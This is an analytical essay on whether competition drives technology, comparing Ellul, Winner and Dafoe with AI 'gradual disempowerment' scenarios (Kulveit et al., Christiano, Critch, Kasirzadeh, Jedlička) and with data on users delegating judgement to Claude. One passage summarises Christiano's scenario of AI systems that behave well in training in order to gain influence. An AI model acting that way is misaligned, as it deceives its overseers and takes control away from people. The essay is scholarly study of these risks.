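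In *Technological Change and the International System* (2021), the political scientist Helen Milner and the data journalist Sondre Solstad looked for the effect of competition on real countries. They wanted to explain why many countries adopt many technologies quickly in some periods and slowly in others. They studied adoption rather than invention because most countries get most of their technology from abroad.

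Their theory begins with opposition at home. New technology threatens existing businesses, which lobby the government to block it, while consumers want it. A government that gives in to the businesses may leave the country too weak to stand up to a foreign rival. In their model, the government chooses a level of support for the technology, *s*, that maximises

3*V*(*s*) + *g*_f(*s*) + *g*_c(*s*)

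*V* is the expected result of disputes with other countries, and it improves with more technology. More support lowers *g*_f, the technology's benefit to existing firms, and raises *g*_c, its benefit to consumers. *V* counts three times because the government, the firms and the consumers all suffer if the country loses a dispute.

Competition increases the weight of *V*. When one country is far stronger than another, the weaker one backs down, and a few more railways would not change that. But if they are closely matched, both may stand firm, and a small technical advantage could decide the outcome. Milner and Solstad therefore expected countries to adopt technology faster when power was more evenly spread.

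To measure this, they used each state's average share of the world's population, urban population, military spending, soldiers, iron and steel production, and energy use. If *πᵢ* is the share of state *i* and there are *n* states, the concentration of power is

√[(Σ*πᵢ*² − 1/*n*) / (1 − 1/*n*)]

The measure of how concentrated power is among states equals 0 when all states are equally strong and 1 when one state holds all the power. Between 1816 and 2008 it varied from 0.22 to 0.42. Milner and Solstad compared it with the yearly growth in use per person of twenty technologies, including railways, telephones and tractors, in nearly 160 countries from 1820 to 2008. They added about 16,000 observations to an existing dataset, and their main regression used 82,567. It controlled for wars, civil wars, how democratic each country was, and how much its neighbours already used the technology.

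Countries adopted technologies faster when concentration was lower. A fall of one standard deviation, from 0.28 to 0.24, raised expected growth in use from 4.26 to 5.6 per cent a year. After twenty years at the higher rate, a country would have 3 times as many telephones or tractors per person, compared with 2.3 times at the lower rate. The effect was about 20 per cent stronger when Milner and Solstad left out televisions and cash machines, which they thought were of little use in a conflict.

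They also ran Granger tests, which check whether past values of one variable help predict another better than that variable's own past values do alone. Changes in concentration helped predict later changes in adoption over one to four years, but not the reverse. This is evidence about timing and does not prove causation. Drezner argues in *Technological change and international relations* (2019) that influence runs both ways, and Milner and Solstad agree that it probably does in the long run.

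Sweden's railways are a historical example of competition driving technological change. For more than a quarter of a century, the Swedish parliament debated and rejected state funding for them. Count Adolph Eugene von Rosen twice obtained royal permission to build them with private money in the 1840s, and failed both times. In October 1853 the Crimean War began between Russia and the Ottoman Empire, and Britain and France later joined it. Parliament met that November and soon approved large public investments. Johan August Gripenstedt, later the finance minister, compared railways to fortifications. The military uses of railways were already well known, but the war made defence more urgent. By the early 1870s, Sweden was spending almost 15 per cent of government revenue on building railways.

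The Swedish case supports the idea that foreign threats can overcome domestic opposition, but it fits the statistical result less closely. Concentration fell by only a third of a standard deviation between 1845 and 1853. By Milner and Solstad's estimate, a drop that size would raise the growth in use by about half a percentage point a year, which is far too little to explain why a country suddenly built a railway network. The war probably mattered much more than the gradual shift in the balance of power.

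The statistical evidence is also weaker than a sample of 82,567 observations would normally provide. Every country has the same value for concentration in a given year, so the data contain fewer than 200 values of this key variable. The main regression treats each country's history with each technology as separate evidence when estimating uncertainty, although a world war or a global boom affects them all at once. Milner and Solstad also ran a test with one observation for each of 188 years. In that test, concentration alone accounted for about 40 per cent of the variation in the speed of adoption, but its estimated effect fell by more than a third when they added the average level of democracy.

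Another gap between the study and Dafoe's theory is that Milner and Solstad measured how fast countries adopted technologies, and did not test whether competition pushed them all towards the same ones. They also did not find that concentration predicted when people invented the twenty technologies. The study is moderately good evidence that rivalry speeds up the spread of existing technology, but it does not show how far rivalry determines which technologies exist.

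### When competition has this effect

Competition can keep technology on a course that nobody chose under four conditions:

- Rivalry is strong enough that those who fall behind lose something important, such as customers, territory or independence.
- No authority can make all the rivals follow the same rule.
- The technology or institution gives a real advantage over rivals.
- Rivals gain ground, or copy one another, faster than people can organise a political response.

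Japan shows how technological change can slow when rivalry weakens and speed up when it returns. Portuguese traders brought guns there in 1543, during a long civil war, and within a few decades Japanese smiths were making them in large numbers. The Tokugawa shoguns, who had defeated their rivals by 1615, controlled gunmaking and ordered few new weapons. Historians dispute how rare guns became, and farmers kept many to protect their crops, but military technology changed little for two centuries. American warships arrived in 1853, and within twenty years a new government had replaced the shogunate, introduced conscription and opened a railway. The shoguns had been able to restrain their rivals inside Japan, but they could not restrain the Americans.

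To restrain competition, an authority also has to use its power. The US Air Force and Navy competed over missiles for decades, although Congress paid for both and could have stopped either. Likewise, a government can ban child labour for all the firms in its country at once, so that no firm loses by giving it up. Independent states have no government above them, though they have sometimes made agreements that restrained them all.

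The advantage must be real, but only relative to rivals. If two countries each double their armies, neither is safer than before and both are poorer, but a country that didn't double its army while its rival did would be even worse off. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns against assuming that cultural selection favours practices that serve people's interests, because a practice can spread without serving them. Dafoe's theory therefore differs from the optimistic view that whatever survives competition must be good for people.

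How fast rivals gain ground depends on the size of their advantage. In the growth example, organisations growing by 5 per cent take about 160 years to reach half of total output. At 3 per cent they would take about 470 years, giving people many generations to notice and respond, and at 10 per cent only about 60. A country at war may have to adapt within months, which is why governments accept wartime measures such as rationing and conscription that voters would otherwise resist.

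*Modelling the emergence of open-ended cultural evolution* (2025) offers some support for the idea that the strength of selection matters. It simulates societies in which techniques change together with people's needs, problems and goals. Technology kept growing without limit only when selection on both was fairly strong. When chance dominated, societies failed to produce resources quickly enough and stopped changing. A simulation cannot show that real societies work like this, but it suggests how reverse adaptation could happen across a whole population, since goals that suited the available techniques spread along with them.

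### Does rivalry replace technique?

Dafoe's mechanism supports some of Ellul's view by explaining how technology can follow a course that no one sets while everyone involved makes decisions, and why replacing a minister or a director may change little. It also fills a gap in Ellul's idea of efficiency, since he never explained who chooses the standard by which a method counts as efficient. Under strong rivalry nobody has to choose it, because firms and states that judge their methods by other standards tend to lose ground to those that judge them by what helps to win.

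If competition drives technological change, then rivalry is the cause, and technique is one of the things it spreads. Ellul compared American and Soviet factories and concluded that technique mattered more than ownership. But the two countries were also rivals. In 1931 Joseph Stalin said that the Soviet Union was 50 or 100 years behind the advanced countries and would "go under" unless it caught up in ten. Fear of losing a war explains the similarity between the factories at least as well as a shared devotion to efficiency does.

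The two theories also differ on what happens when rivalry is weak. Ellul's predicts that people will still adopt the most efficient methods, because they can't help seeing that four is more than three, while Dafoe's predicts that they will have more freedom to refuse. The Swedish parliament refused railways for decades, although they eventually cut the cost of freight by more than half and journey times by nine-tenths. Milner and Solstad also cite an estimate by the economists Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn that lobbying accounts for half of the observed variation in how technologies spread. Efficiency is evidently not enough to overcome opposition from people who would lose by a new method, and rivalry is one of the things that can help overcome it.

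Ellul could reply that states compete by technical means because people already think technically, so rivalry is only the form technique takes in politics. This is partly right, because a ruler who had never thought of comparing weapons by their results could not win an arms race. But people fought and copied one another's weapons long before they habitually compared methods in every field. Rivalry does not, however, explain everything Ellul called technique. Schools came to judge reading by words per minute without pressure from a foreign army, and some offices keep timing their clerks even when they have no competitors.

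The disagreement matters most for what might restore control. Ellul expected technical systems to keep joining together until a centralised state coordinated them, which he saw as the completion of technique. On Dafoe's account, a state without rivals would be under much less pressure to adopt new technology, and could keep an inferior weapon or a slower railway. Its people would not necessarily have more control. The Tokugawa shoguns had this kind of freedom for two centuries, and Japanese peasants had no say in how the shoguns used it.

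## Gradual disempowerment compared with Ellul and Winner

The Tokugawa shoguns and the lords under them lived on taxes that peasants paid in rice. When villagers protested after a bad harvest, a lord often lowered the tax, because peasants who starved or ran away would grow nothing the following year. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that governments and economies do much of what they do for people because they need them in this way, and that AI could end that need. People would then gradually lose influence, even if no AI system tried to seize power.

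### The argument in six claims

Kulveit and colleagues use the word "alignment" for how far a system satisfies what people want, whether the system is a computer program or a government. They do not claim that today's institutions are just. Their argument consists of six claims:

1. Governments, economies and other large systems mostly give people what they want at present, although nothing guarantees this.
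2. People keep these systems aligned explicitly, by acts such as voting and choosing what to buy, and implicitly, because the systems rely on human labour and thought.
3. If the systems come to rely less on people, both explicit and implicit alignment will weaken.
4. The systems already reward some things that are bad for people, and AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than people do.
5. The systems affect one another, so a failure in one can make the others worse.
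6. If they all drift far enough, people will no longer be able to command resources or influence events, and may not even be able to stay alive.

A government may build schools because voters demand them, which is explicit alignment. It may also build them because it needs taxpayers and soldiers who can read. This is implicit alignment, and it gives even a dictator a reason to build schools. Kulveit and colleagues think people overlook implicit alignment because nobody has ever lived without it.

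Some deliberate acts also work only against an institution that needs the people who take part. In March 1920 soldiers seized Berlin and made Wolfgang Kapp chancellor. The elected government fled, and its supporters called a general strike. The trains stopped, the city lost its gas and electricity, and officials at the central bank refused to pay out money. Kapp gave up after four days. If machines had run the railways and the bank on his orders, the same strike would have achieved very little.

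The third claim depends on AI being different from earlier machines. A calculator does arithmetic, but someone still has to know what to calculate. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to do both. They think firms that keep people in charge will lose business to firms that don't. Labor law adds to the pressure by requiring employers to pay minimum wages and social security contributions for people but not for software. Expectations matter too. Students who think translators will soon have no work won't train as translators, so employers will run short of them and have another reason to use AI.

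### How much the economy still depends on people

Kulveit and colleagues say that in the United States, labour's share of GDP had stayed at around 60 per cent for over a century and consumer spending was around 70 per cent of GDP. They use these figures to show how much people drive both supply and demand.

Labour's share now looks much less stable. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026* reports a record low, and the Bureau's *Nonfarm Business Sector* series (2026) shows its index of the share falling by another 0.7 per cent in the third quarter. Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026) cites a different measure, from the Commerce Department, which put pay and benefits at 49.6 per cent of gross domestic income that quarter.

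The 60 per cent comes from a different series, so these figures do not mean that labour has lost seven points or more since *Gradual Disempowerment* appeared. In *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low*, Phillips (2026) reports that the share in businesses outside farming was 66.2 per cent in late 1960 and has mostly been between 54 and 57 per cent since 2010. According to EconoTimes' *US labor share of national income falls to record low* (2026), Michael Barr of the Federal Reserve dates the start of the decline to 2001. That was two decades before ChatGPT, so AI cannot have caused most of the decline.

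Consumer spending was about 68 per cent of GDP in 2024, slightly more than in 2000. Households therefore kept their share of demand while labour's share of income fell, partly because households also receive dividends, pensions and benefits. Kulveit and colleagues are right that people without wages would have less to spend unless someone redistributed income. But a falling labour share does not by itself show that consumers are losing influence.

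### Relative and absolute disempowerment

Suppose an economy has total spending of 100, of which consumers control 70. It grows until total spending is 2,000, of which consumers control 200. At unchanged prices they can buy nearly three times as much as before, but their share of spending has fallen from 70 to 10 per cent. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. People may be comfortable, and the economy may look healthy, while most of what it produces has nothing to do with them.

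Now suppose that companies run by AI want land for power stations and data centres, and land becomes five times as expensive. The consumers' 200 buys only as much land as 40 did before, so they can afford less land than when they started. If the same thing happens to food and energy, people may be unable to meet their basic needs even while the economy grows, which is absolute disempowerment.

Kulveit and colleagues compare relative disempowerment in culture to the position of many Indigenous peoples in North America. Indigenous artists have better tools and reach more people than ever, but their cultures are marginal within the countries where they live. The comparison usefully shows how a group's culture can flourish while the group has little say over its surroundings. But it leaves out the violence and theft of land that other people used to marginalize Indigenous peoples.

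### How the economy, culture and state could fail together

Kulveit and colleagues argue that using one of these systems to correct another can shift the problem between them. For example, if automation leaves people without wages, the government can tax AI companies and pay everyone an income. This would move the problem from the economy to the state, because citizens would depend on the government for money while the government would no longer depend on them for taxes.

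Alaska shows the risk on a small scale. Since 1982 the state has paid its residents a yearly dividend from a fund built on oil revenue. In 2016 Governor Bill Walker, facing a budget deficit, cut the payment by half. Alaskans depended on the dividend but still had political influence through their votes, and in 2018 they elected a governor who had campaigned for larger payments.

In culture, harmful ideas have always needed people to spread them, so an ideology that destroyed its followers eventually died out. AI could write, recommend and repeat ideas without this limit. Kulveit and colleagues' early example is "Sydney", a moody and sometimes hostile character that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, and the posts became part of the training data for later models. Other companies' models could then imitate Sydney after a few lines of instruction.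 The harm was small, as Kulveit and colleagues say, and people did most of the spreading.

Governments could respond by regulating what AI says, but that would give them more control over what citizens hear. Giving citizens more direct power over the government would make the state more vulnerable to any AI that had learned to manipulate citizens. Companies could use their profits to influence both politicians and the public. The tobacco industry did this for decades, and Kulveit and colleagues cite it as an example of how power in one system can damage the others.

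The rest of tobacco's history is more encouraging. Governments raised taxes and restricted advertising, courts made companies pay damages, and smoking became much less acceptable. The share of American adults who smoked fell from about 42 per cent in 1965 to about 11 per cent in 2023. Law and culture did eventually correct the market, though too late for millions of smokers. *Gradual Disempowerment* gives good reasons why this would be harder when judges, journalists and officials rely on AI themselves, but it does not show that such corrections would fail. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) similarly criticises gradual scenarios for leaving out society's response.

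### Christiano and Critch

In *What failure looks like* (2019), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano had already described a catastrophe without a sudden takeover. He begins with the difference between goals that are easy to measure and goals that are hard to measure. A campaign can easily find out whether Bob voted for Alice, but not whether Alice will help to create the society Bob wants. Machine learning works by trial and error against a score, so it is likely to improve faster at persuading Bob than at helping him decide.

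The same thing could happen throughout society. Police could reduce the number of reported crimes by discouraging complaints, and investors could grow richer on paper while losing real control of their companies. People would notice and fix some of these problems, until the systems became too complicated to fix without more AI. Christiano called this "going out with a whimper". It extends Goodhart's law. People already game measures, as when a railway lengthens its timetable to look punctual, and Christiano expects machine learning to do the same everywhere.

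The second half of Christiano's post is about AI systems that seek influence and behave well in training because this helps them get it. In that case people would lose control to other agents, so only the first half closely resembles the autonomous technology thesis.

In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, Andrew Critch (2021) coined the term "robust agent-agnostic processes" for processes that tend to reach the same result whoever carries out each step. Critch's everyday example is a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the others keep going and that person catches up, and it hardly matters who walks in front.

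Critch's main example is a story called the Production Web. Companies adopt software that manages their staff, and those that don't adopt it fall behind. The most automated companies increasingly trade with one another, until they can operate without any human workers. They supply people with cheap goods for a while, but eventually use up farmland, drinking water and other things that people need to live. In one variation, engineers lose their jobs before managers, and in another, banks automate instead of being left behind. Both end the same way, because competition keeps rewarding whoever automates next.

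This is Winner's question "What governs?" applied to automation, since replacing one company or manager would not change the ending. But the restaurant is a poor illustration, because the walkers all want to eat there and could go home if they changed their minds. Three versions of an invented story also can't show how robust a real economy's course would be. Critch's practical advice is still sensible. If competition drives the process, making each AI system obey its owner won't be enough, and governments may also need to reduce the competitive pressure.

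### Did these writers get the idea from Ellul or Winner?

*Gradual Disempowerment* cites about seventy works, including Christiano's post, but nothing by Ellul or Winner. It does not cite Critch's 2021 post, although it quotes a later paper by Critch and Stuart Russell that describes a production web. Christiano's and Critch's posts do not name Ellul or Winner either.

The closest link is Allan Dafoe's article on technological determinism, which Kulveit and colleagues cite for its argument that competition limits what societies can choose. Writers can also pick up ideas from works they don't cite, but resemblance alone is no evidence that any of these writers had read *The Technological Society* or *Autonomous Technology*. If they arrived at a similar worry independently, that is slight evidence for it, though stories about runaway machines are common enough to have influenced everyone.

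### Efficiency, dependence and competition

The three theories differ on why the process continues. Ellul pointed to the habit of choosing whatever is most efficient. Winner pointed to drift and to managers' efforts to keep large technical systems running. Kulveit and colleagues, like Dafoe, point mainly to competition.

But some of the examples in *Gradual Disempowerment* don't depend on competition. The paper predicts that people will turn to AI for friendship and therapy because it is patient, cheap and always available. A lonely person who talks to a chatbot isn't trying to outcompete anyone. As more people do this, those who don't may find it harder to take part in social life, an effect Ellul called linkage. People without cars had a similar problem when shops moved out of walking distance.

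### People who adapt and people whom nobody needs

In Ellul's and Winner's accounts, technical systems change people because the systems still need them. Factories need punctual workers, and power companies need customers who want electricity. *Normativity and Productivism* (2026), a paper on AI sign-language tools, quotes Ellul's remark that technology takes people apart to "synthesise a man such as we have never known". The resulting person may be diminished, but the technical system still depends on them.

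Kulveit and colleagues warn that an automated economy could run without people. They compare people in such an economy to cattle on an industrial farm, which live inside a system they neither understand nor influence. The comparison slightly understates the danger, because a farmer still needs the cattle.

This changes what happens to people's ends. Suppose the residents of a town want cheap housing, but the best land is also suitable for data centres. In reverse adaptation, the residents come to believe that a successful town is one with many data centres. In gradual disempowerment, they may want cheap housing as much as ever but be outbid for the land. An opinion poll would reveal only the second problem. People whose ends have become ineffective still know what they have lost, although that may not help them get it back.

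The accounts partly overlap. Kulveit and colleagues also describe AI that manipulates people's values, which would be closer to reverse adaptation. People may also adapt to AI for years before it replaces them. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) suggests that teams of people and AI will probably compete with unaided people before AI competes with everyone. If these teams win business while their human members defer to the AI, important work could stop reflecting human values even though people still do part of it.

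### Why it might be impossible to go back

Ellul thought each technique left problems that only further technique could solve, and Winner thought people became too dependent on large systems to dismantle them. In both accounts, people keep one source of power, because the system stops if enough of them stop working. The Lapland herders and the five town councils, for example, might still have changed course by acting together.

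Gradual disempowerment could remove this possibility. Once AI runs the factories, collects the taxes and guards the buildings, even a unanimous human decision might not be enough, because nobody would be obliged to carry it out. This goes further than the autonomous technology thesis requires. It also means the loss of control may end with AI systems in control. Kulveit and colleagues allow that a great deal of power could pass to these systems, even if none of them had sought it.

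The state would gain power in one sense. It could administer laws more cheaply, watch people more closely and put down protests before they spread, and it would not have to worry about officials refusing orders on moral grounds. This resembles Ellul's prediction of a state that coordinates all techniques. But the politicians in charge might understand little of what their AI systems did, and could find themselves approving decisions they had no practical way to make themselves. Winner's view, that the state has to adapt to the needs of large systems rather than the reverse, may describe their position better.

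### What Winner wrote about computers in 1977

Winner briefly discussed AI when he took up Marvin Minsky's point about evolving programs. He noted that computer scientists hoped to write programs that would surprise their makers, then asked, "What is to stop an incomprehensible program from developing a lethal edge?" He answered that the programmer certainly would not.

This was a good question in 1977, and it is still relevant because companies now sell AI models whose inner workings they only partly understand. But Winner was discussing who would deserve the blame when such a program did harm. He did not suggest that programs might replace so many people that institutions no longer needed the rest.

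Winner came closer in a passage on automated warfare. He drew on a study of the air war in Indochina, edited by Raphael Littauer and Norman Uphoff, which described an operator in an air-conditioned trailer who chose responses to sensor signals and might be hundreds of miles from the fighting. The study also reported the testimony of a retired general who had taken part in war games and had noticed that officers whose weapons killed from a distance were much more willing to use enormous firepower. Winner concluded that a sense of personal responsibility restrains people, and that complex systems weaken that sense.

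Kulveit and colleagues make a related argument about soldiers and police, who can refuse orders to attack their own people. The operator in the trailer is less likely to refuse than a soldier in the street, but he still can, whereas an autonomous weapon that works as intended cannot. The general's testimony is weak evidence, and Winner said he knew of no rigorous studies of the question.

### Did institutions serve people because they needed them?

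*Gradual Disempowerment* adds the premise that human participation has kept institutions aligned. The sociologist Charles Tilly, whom Kulveit and colleagues cite, argued that European rulers granted people more rights partly because they needed taxes and soldiers for their wars. After Sweden introduced conscription in 1901, campaigners for the vote used the slogan "one man, one gun, one vote", and most men got the vote in 1909.

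Resource-rich states, which political scientists call rentier states, offer a test because a government funded by oil needs less from its citizens. In 2001 Michael Ross found that oil wealth was associated with less democracy, even after accounting for other differences between countries. But in 2011 Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over long periods and found that they did not generally become less democratic as their resource income rose. Norway was already a democracy when companies found oil there in 1969 and has remained one, but it is not a clean test because most Norwegian adults still work and pay taxes.

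People in rentier states are not always poor. *Position* (2026), a paper proposing a tax on the use of AI, says that most people in Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. This is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, whose governments have spent oil money on free schools and hospitals for their citizens. Saudis have no vote on who governs them, but many live well. Their situation looks more like relative than absolute disempowerment.

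Qatar is harder for Kulveit and colleagues to explain. Foreigners make up more than nine-tenths of its workforce, so the economy depends on them far more than on Qatari citizens. Yet the citizens receive most of the benefits, and until 2020 most foreign workers could not change jobs without their employer's permission. Slaveholders also depended on the labour of the people they enslaved. Being needed evidently gives people influence only if they can safely organise, leave or refuse to work.

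Some groups have influence even though they do little paid work. British governments have raised the state pension in almost every year since 2011 by the highest of inflation, earnings growth and 2.5 per cent. Pensioners vote in large numbers, so explicit alignment works for them with little help from their labour. People with disabilities, including many who could not get jobs, won the Americans with Disabilities Act in 1990 by organising and protesting.

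But these groups live among people who work. Younger voters have elderly parents and expect to grow old themselves, and workers' taxes pay for much of what pensioners receive. There is no example of a country where almost nobody's labour is needed, but English landowners are a partial precedent, because industry gradually made them less important to the economy. They still controlled the House of Lords, which could block most laws until 1911, well over a century after factories began to spread. Political influence can outlast economic importance for generations, though with AI people might have much less time.

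The premise is about half right. Dependence on human participation has helped people win rights, but it was never enough on its own, and established rights can survive for a long time after that dependence weakens. Losing human participation would probably be most dangerous where people have no vote, no independent courts and no way to organise.

### Measuring how much people hand over to AI

Sharma and colleagues looked for signs that people let AI think or decide for them. Two of them, Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud, also worked on *Gradual Disempowerment*. The team used AI models to classify 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's Claude from one week in December 2025 by whether they might give users false beliefs, replace their moral judgements or lead them to act against their own values. Asking for help with a spreadsheet formula would not count, but some users spent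 50 or more exchanges asking Claude what to say to a romantic partner and apparently sent its words unchanged.

Severe cases were rare. The most common, a serious risk of false beliefs, appeared in 0.076 per cent of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Moderate or severe risks of any kind appeared in about 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in less than 1 per cent of those about software. In 0.048 per cent of all conversations, users seemed to have actually adopted a false belief, and in 0.018 per cent they had acted in a way that did not reflect their values. Some sent messages that Claude had drafted and immediately regretted it. The true rates may be higher, since people who regret following a chatbot's advice seldom tell the chatbot.

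The AI's ratings came within one level of human ratings more than 95 per cent of the time. This is a lenient test because the scale had only four levels, from none to severe.

Sharma and colleagues also studied conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. Moderate or severe risks became more common, especially after May 2025, but different people may have been leaving ratings by then. Users gave conversations with these risks a thumbs-up more often than average. This fits reverse adaptation better than replacement, since people seemed to approve of handing over their judgement. But it may only show that people like a chatbot that agrees with them.

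Other figures concern tasks rather than judgement. Anthropic found that in November 2025 users worked with Claude on a task in 52 per cent of conversations on its website and handed the task over in 45 per cent. Handing over had been more common in its previous report. By February 2026 the collaborative share was 53 per cent, according to PPC Land. Businesses that connected Claude to their own software still mostly handed over whole tasks, as Anthropic had also found in the November data.

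The website figures may miss where delegation is growing. In its June 2026 report, Anthropic compared ordinary conversations with Claude Code, a product in which the model carries out longer tasks by itself. Producing a blog post or article typically took 13 exchanges in a conversation but only one instruction from a person in Claude Code. About two-thirds of the difference in autonomy between the products came from people delegating more of the same tasks rather than bringing different ones.

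Anthropic also surveyed about 9,700 regular users. More than a third expected AI to be able to do most or nearly all of their work tasks within a year. Those who delegated most to AI were the most optimistic about their pay and job security. They may be right about themselves, but early users often benefit from a technology that later harms others, as the first snowmobile owners in Lapland did. The sample was also unrepresentative, since about 30 per cent worked in computing and mathematics, compared with 4 per cent of American workers.

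None of this measures whether institutions still need people. A company could hand over most of its writing to AI yet still be unable to operate for a day without its staff. More direct measures would be how long an organisation could keep running if its employees stopped work, or how much of a government's revenue comes from people's earnings. In 2024 individual income taxes and payroll taxes supplied more than four-fifths of American federal revenue, so by the second measure the federal government still depends heavily on its people.

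### What Kulveit and colleagues propose

Kulveit and colleagues recommend starting with better measurement. They want statisticians to track AI's share of GDP separately from the shares of labour and capital, and to find out how many of companies' major decisions AI makes. They also suggest monitoring how much popular culture AI produces, and whether laws are becoming too complicated for people to understand.

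"Gradual Disempowerment" proposes limiting AI's influence by requiring human oversight of critical decisions, restricting AI's ownership of assets, and taxing revenue from AI, partly to subsidise human participation in important sectors. To strengthen people's influence, it suggests faster and more representative democratic procedures, AI output that people can understand, and AI delegates that argue for a person's interests. The proposal for understandable output resembles one of Winner's principles for choosing technologies, although he also wanted people to help design them.

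*Position* urges governments to tax AI before they lose their incentive to look after citizens. The money could support people who had lost their jobs, but a government that depended on that revenue would have the same reason to protect the AI industry that an oil state has to protect its wells. Spending the money on keeping people in necessary jobs would preserve more of their bargaining power than paying them an income. But it would cost more, and employers would have a reason to evade any rule requiring them to keep workers they did not need.

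Kulveit and colleagues recognise this problem and expect limits on AI to be mostly stopgaps. They say that nobody has a concrete and plausible plan for preventing gradual disempowerment, and they call for research on "ecosystem alignment", or how to keep a whole society of people and AI systems serving human interests. They add that the limits need international agreement, because if only some countries accept slower growth to keep people in charge, the most powerful economies may be the ones whose people have the least influence.

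## Resistance and restraint: whether societies can change a technology's course

Limits on AI would need people to campaign for them, and Kulveit and colleagues say little about who would do so. Petr Jedlička, of the Czech Academy of Sciences, centres his criticism on this omission in *Why do we need social singularity?* (August 2026). He calls gradual scenarios of AI catastrophe "essentially technologically deterministic" because they include only feedback that makes the danger worse. In these scenarios, people lose their jobs and influence but never organise an opposition strong enough to change the outcome.

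His other target is the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh's account in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024). It distinguishes a decisive catastrophe, in which one superintelligent system suddenly overwhelms humanity, from an accumulative one, in which many smaller harms weaken society until a shock causes a permanent collapse. In her example, set in 2040, automation has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025, and companies have resisted the taxes that would fund an income for everyone. A cyberattack then cuts off electricity on three continents, markets crash, people riot, and governments are too busy with their own emergencies to cooperate. Under gradual disempowerment, by contrast, the economy and the state may keep working smoothly without people.

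Positive feedback amplifies a change, as when a microphone picks up its own loudspeaker, and negative feedback counteracts it, as when a thermostat turns off the heating. Jedlička says that the accounts by Kasirzadeh and by Kulveit and colleagues contain "exclusively" positive feedback. This is too strong, because both include corrections, although these are expected to fail. Kasirzadeh draws accumulating risk as a zigzag to allow for "local recoveries", and mentions in a note a threshold beyond which negative feedback can no longer contain the process. Kulveit and colleagues say that societies have gradually learned to resist harmful ideologies, but fear that AI will produce new ones too quickly for this to continue.

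Jedlička is right that neither account examines this expectation closely. In Kasirzadeh's account, governments respond with more surveillance when citizens resist it. That has happened, but governments have also backed down. In 2010 the British government scrapped its new identity cards after a long campaign against them, and later destroyed the database.

Jedlička's charge of determinism is also milder than it sounds. He explains in a footnote that by "determinism" he partly means a way of writing scenarios that gives too much weight to technical momentum. Neither Kasirzadeh nor Kulveit and colleagues claim that people could not change the outcome, and all of them recommend policies to prevent it.

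### How people respond to a technology

Jedlička starts with how people interpret a technology, because they act on what they believe about it. He borrows an example from the sociologist Robert Merton. If enough customers believe that a sound bank is about to fail, they withdraw their money and it does fail. Similarly, Jedlička thinks that whether the public blames AI for a round of lay-offs matters more than whether AI caused them.

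A determinist interpretation does not necessarily make people passive. Technology and Society's *Is the AI "Revolution" the Latest Example of Technological Change Driving History?* (2026) criticizes the American senator Bernie Sanders for describing AI in a lecture as a force acting on society from outside. But in the same lecture, Sanders called for a 32-hour working week with no loss of pay.

Beliefs have more effect when people organise around them. Jedlička's examples of mobilisation include the Luddites of 1811 and 1812 and the farm labourers who destroyed threshing machines in the Swing Riots of 1830. He says the direct impact of such revolts was often short-lived, which is true of the Luddites, against whom the government sent about 12,000 troops. But the historians Eric Hobsbawm and George Rudé concluded in *Captain Swing* (1969) that farmers did not bring back threshing machines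 on the old scale after the Swing Riots. The authorities hanged 19 of the labourers and transported nearly 500 to Australia.

Counter-mobilisation occurs when people who benefit from a technology organise to defend it. Jedlička imagines a bloc of "AI-loyalists" (AI companies, their employees and their suppliers) in conflict with "anti-AI radicals" who have lost their jobs or their independence.

Early decisions can also become hard to reverse, which Jedlička calls lock-in. In 1846 the British Parliament required most new passenger railways to use the narrower of two track widths. The Great Western Railway's wider track had allowed faster trains, but other companies had already laid about seven times as many miles of the narrow kind. The Great Western did not finish converting its wide track until 1892. Jedlička thinks AI companies are making similar choices now, such as whether to let other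 people download and modify their models. Lock-in can help or hinder resistance, depending on whether opponents act before or after a system is established.

He also expects countries to diverge. The European Union and China have binding rules on AI, whereas the United States has relied largely on voluntary measures, so people in different countries may lose influence at different speeds or not at all. This is a fair objection to a single worldwide forecast. But if countries that restrain AI fall behind those that don't, competition could reduce these differences.

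Finally, Jedlička discusses reactance, which the psychologist Jack Brehm described in 1966. People who feel that somebody is taking away their freedom become motivated to get it back. An employee whose manager makes her follow an AI's timetable might rebel even if she would have chosen the same hours herself. But people can also become attached to AI. Jedlička cites an experiment by Nozawa and colleagues in which children bonded within days with robots that could not speak. The spread of companion robots could therefore create both devoted users and angry opponents.

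Jedlička uses the term "social singularity" for the point at which people's expectations of very advanced AI provoke a response strong enough to redirect its development. A forecast of superintelligence could therefore prevent what it predicts, but it could also help bring it about. Technology and Society describes the letter that Albert Einstein signed in August 1939, warning President Roosevelt that uranium could be used to make extremely powerful bombs. The letter helped to start the American bomb project, which its supporters saw as a race against Germany, although the Germans never made a sustained effort to build a bomb.

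Jedlička does not predict which responses will prevail. He accepts that events could follow the gradual scenarios for a long time before a revolt, and that a failed revolt could strengthen the people in power. His paper gives good reason to be less confident in those scenarios, but it is compatible with almost any future.

### Resistance needs leverage

People can oppose a technology and still be unable to stop it. The Berlin general strike of 1920 brought down Kapp because he needed the strikers. A strike would have less force if AI could do the strikers' work. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to weaken boycotts too, because consumers would control a smaller share of spending. They also expect refusals to work in harmful industries to have less effect, because companies could do without recruits. Opposition might therefore grow while its effect shrank, a possibility that Jedlička's list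 of mechanisms does not rule out.

The Hollywood writers' strike of 2023, one of Jedlička's examples of resistance, also supports this reply. After 148 days the studios agreed, among other things, not to require writers to use AI. The writers won because the studios still needed them to write scripts.

Workers' power to resist AI by striking can depend on timing. In a hypothetical industry, people at first do all the work and none of them would strike against AI. Each year the share of workers willing to strike rises by 5 percentage points, while AI takes over another 5 per cent of the work. After ten years half the workers would strike, but people do only half the work, so a strike would stop a quarter of the industry, the most it ever could. If workers need to stop a fifth of the industry to win concessions, they can do so only between about five and a half and fourteen and a half years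 after the start.

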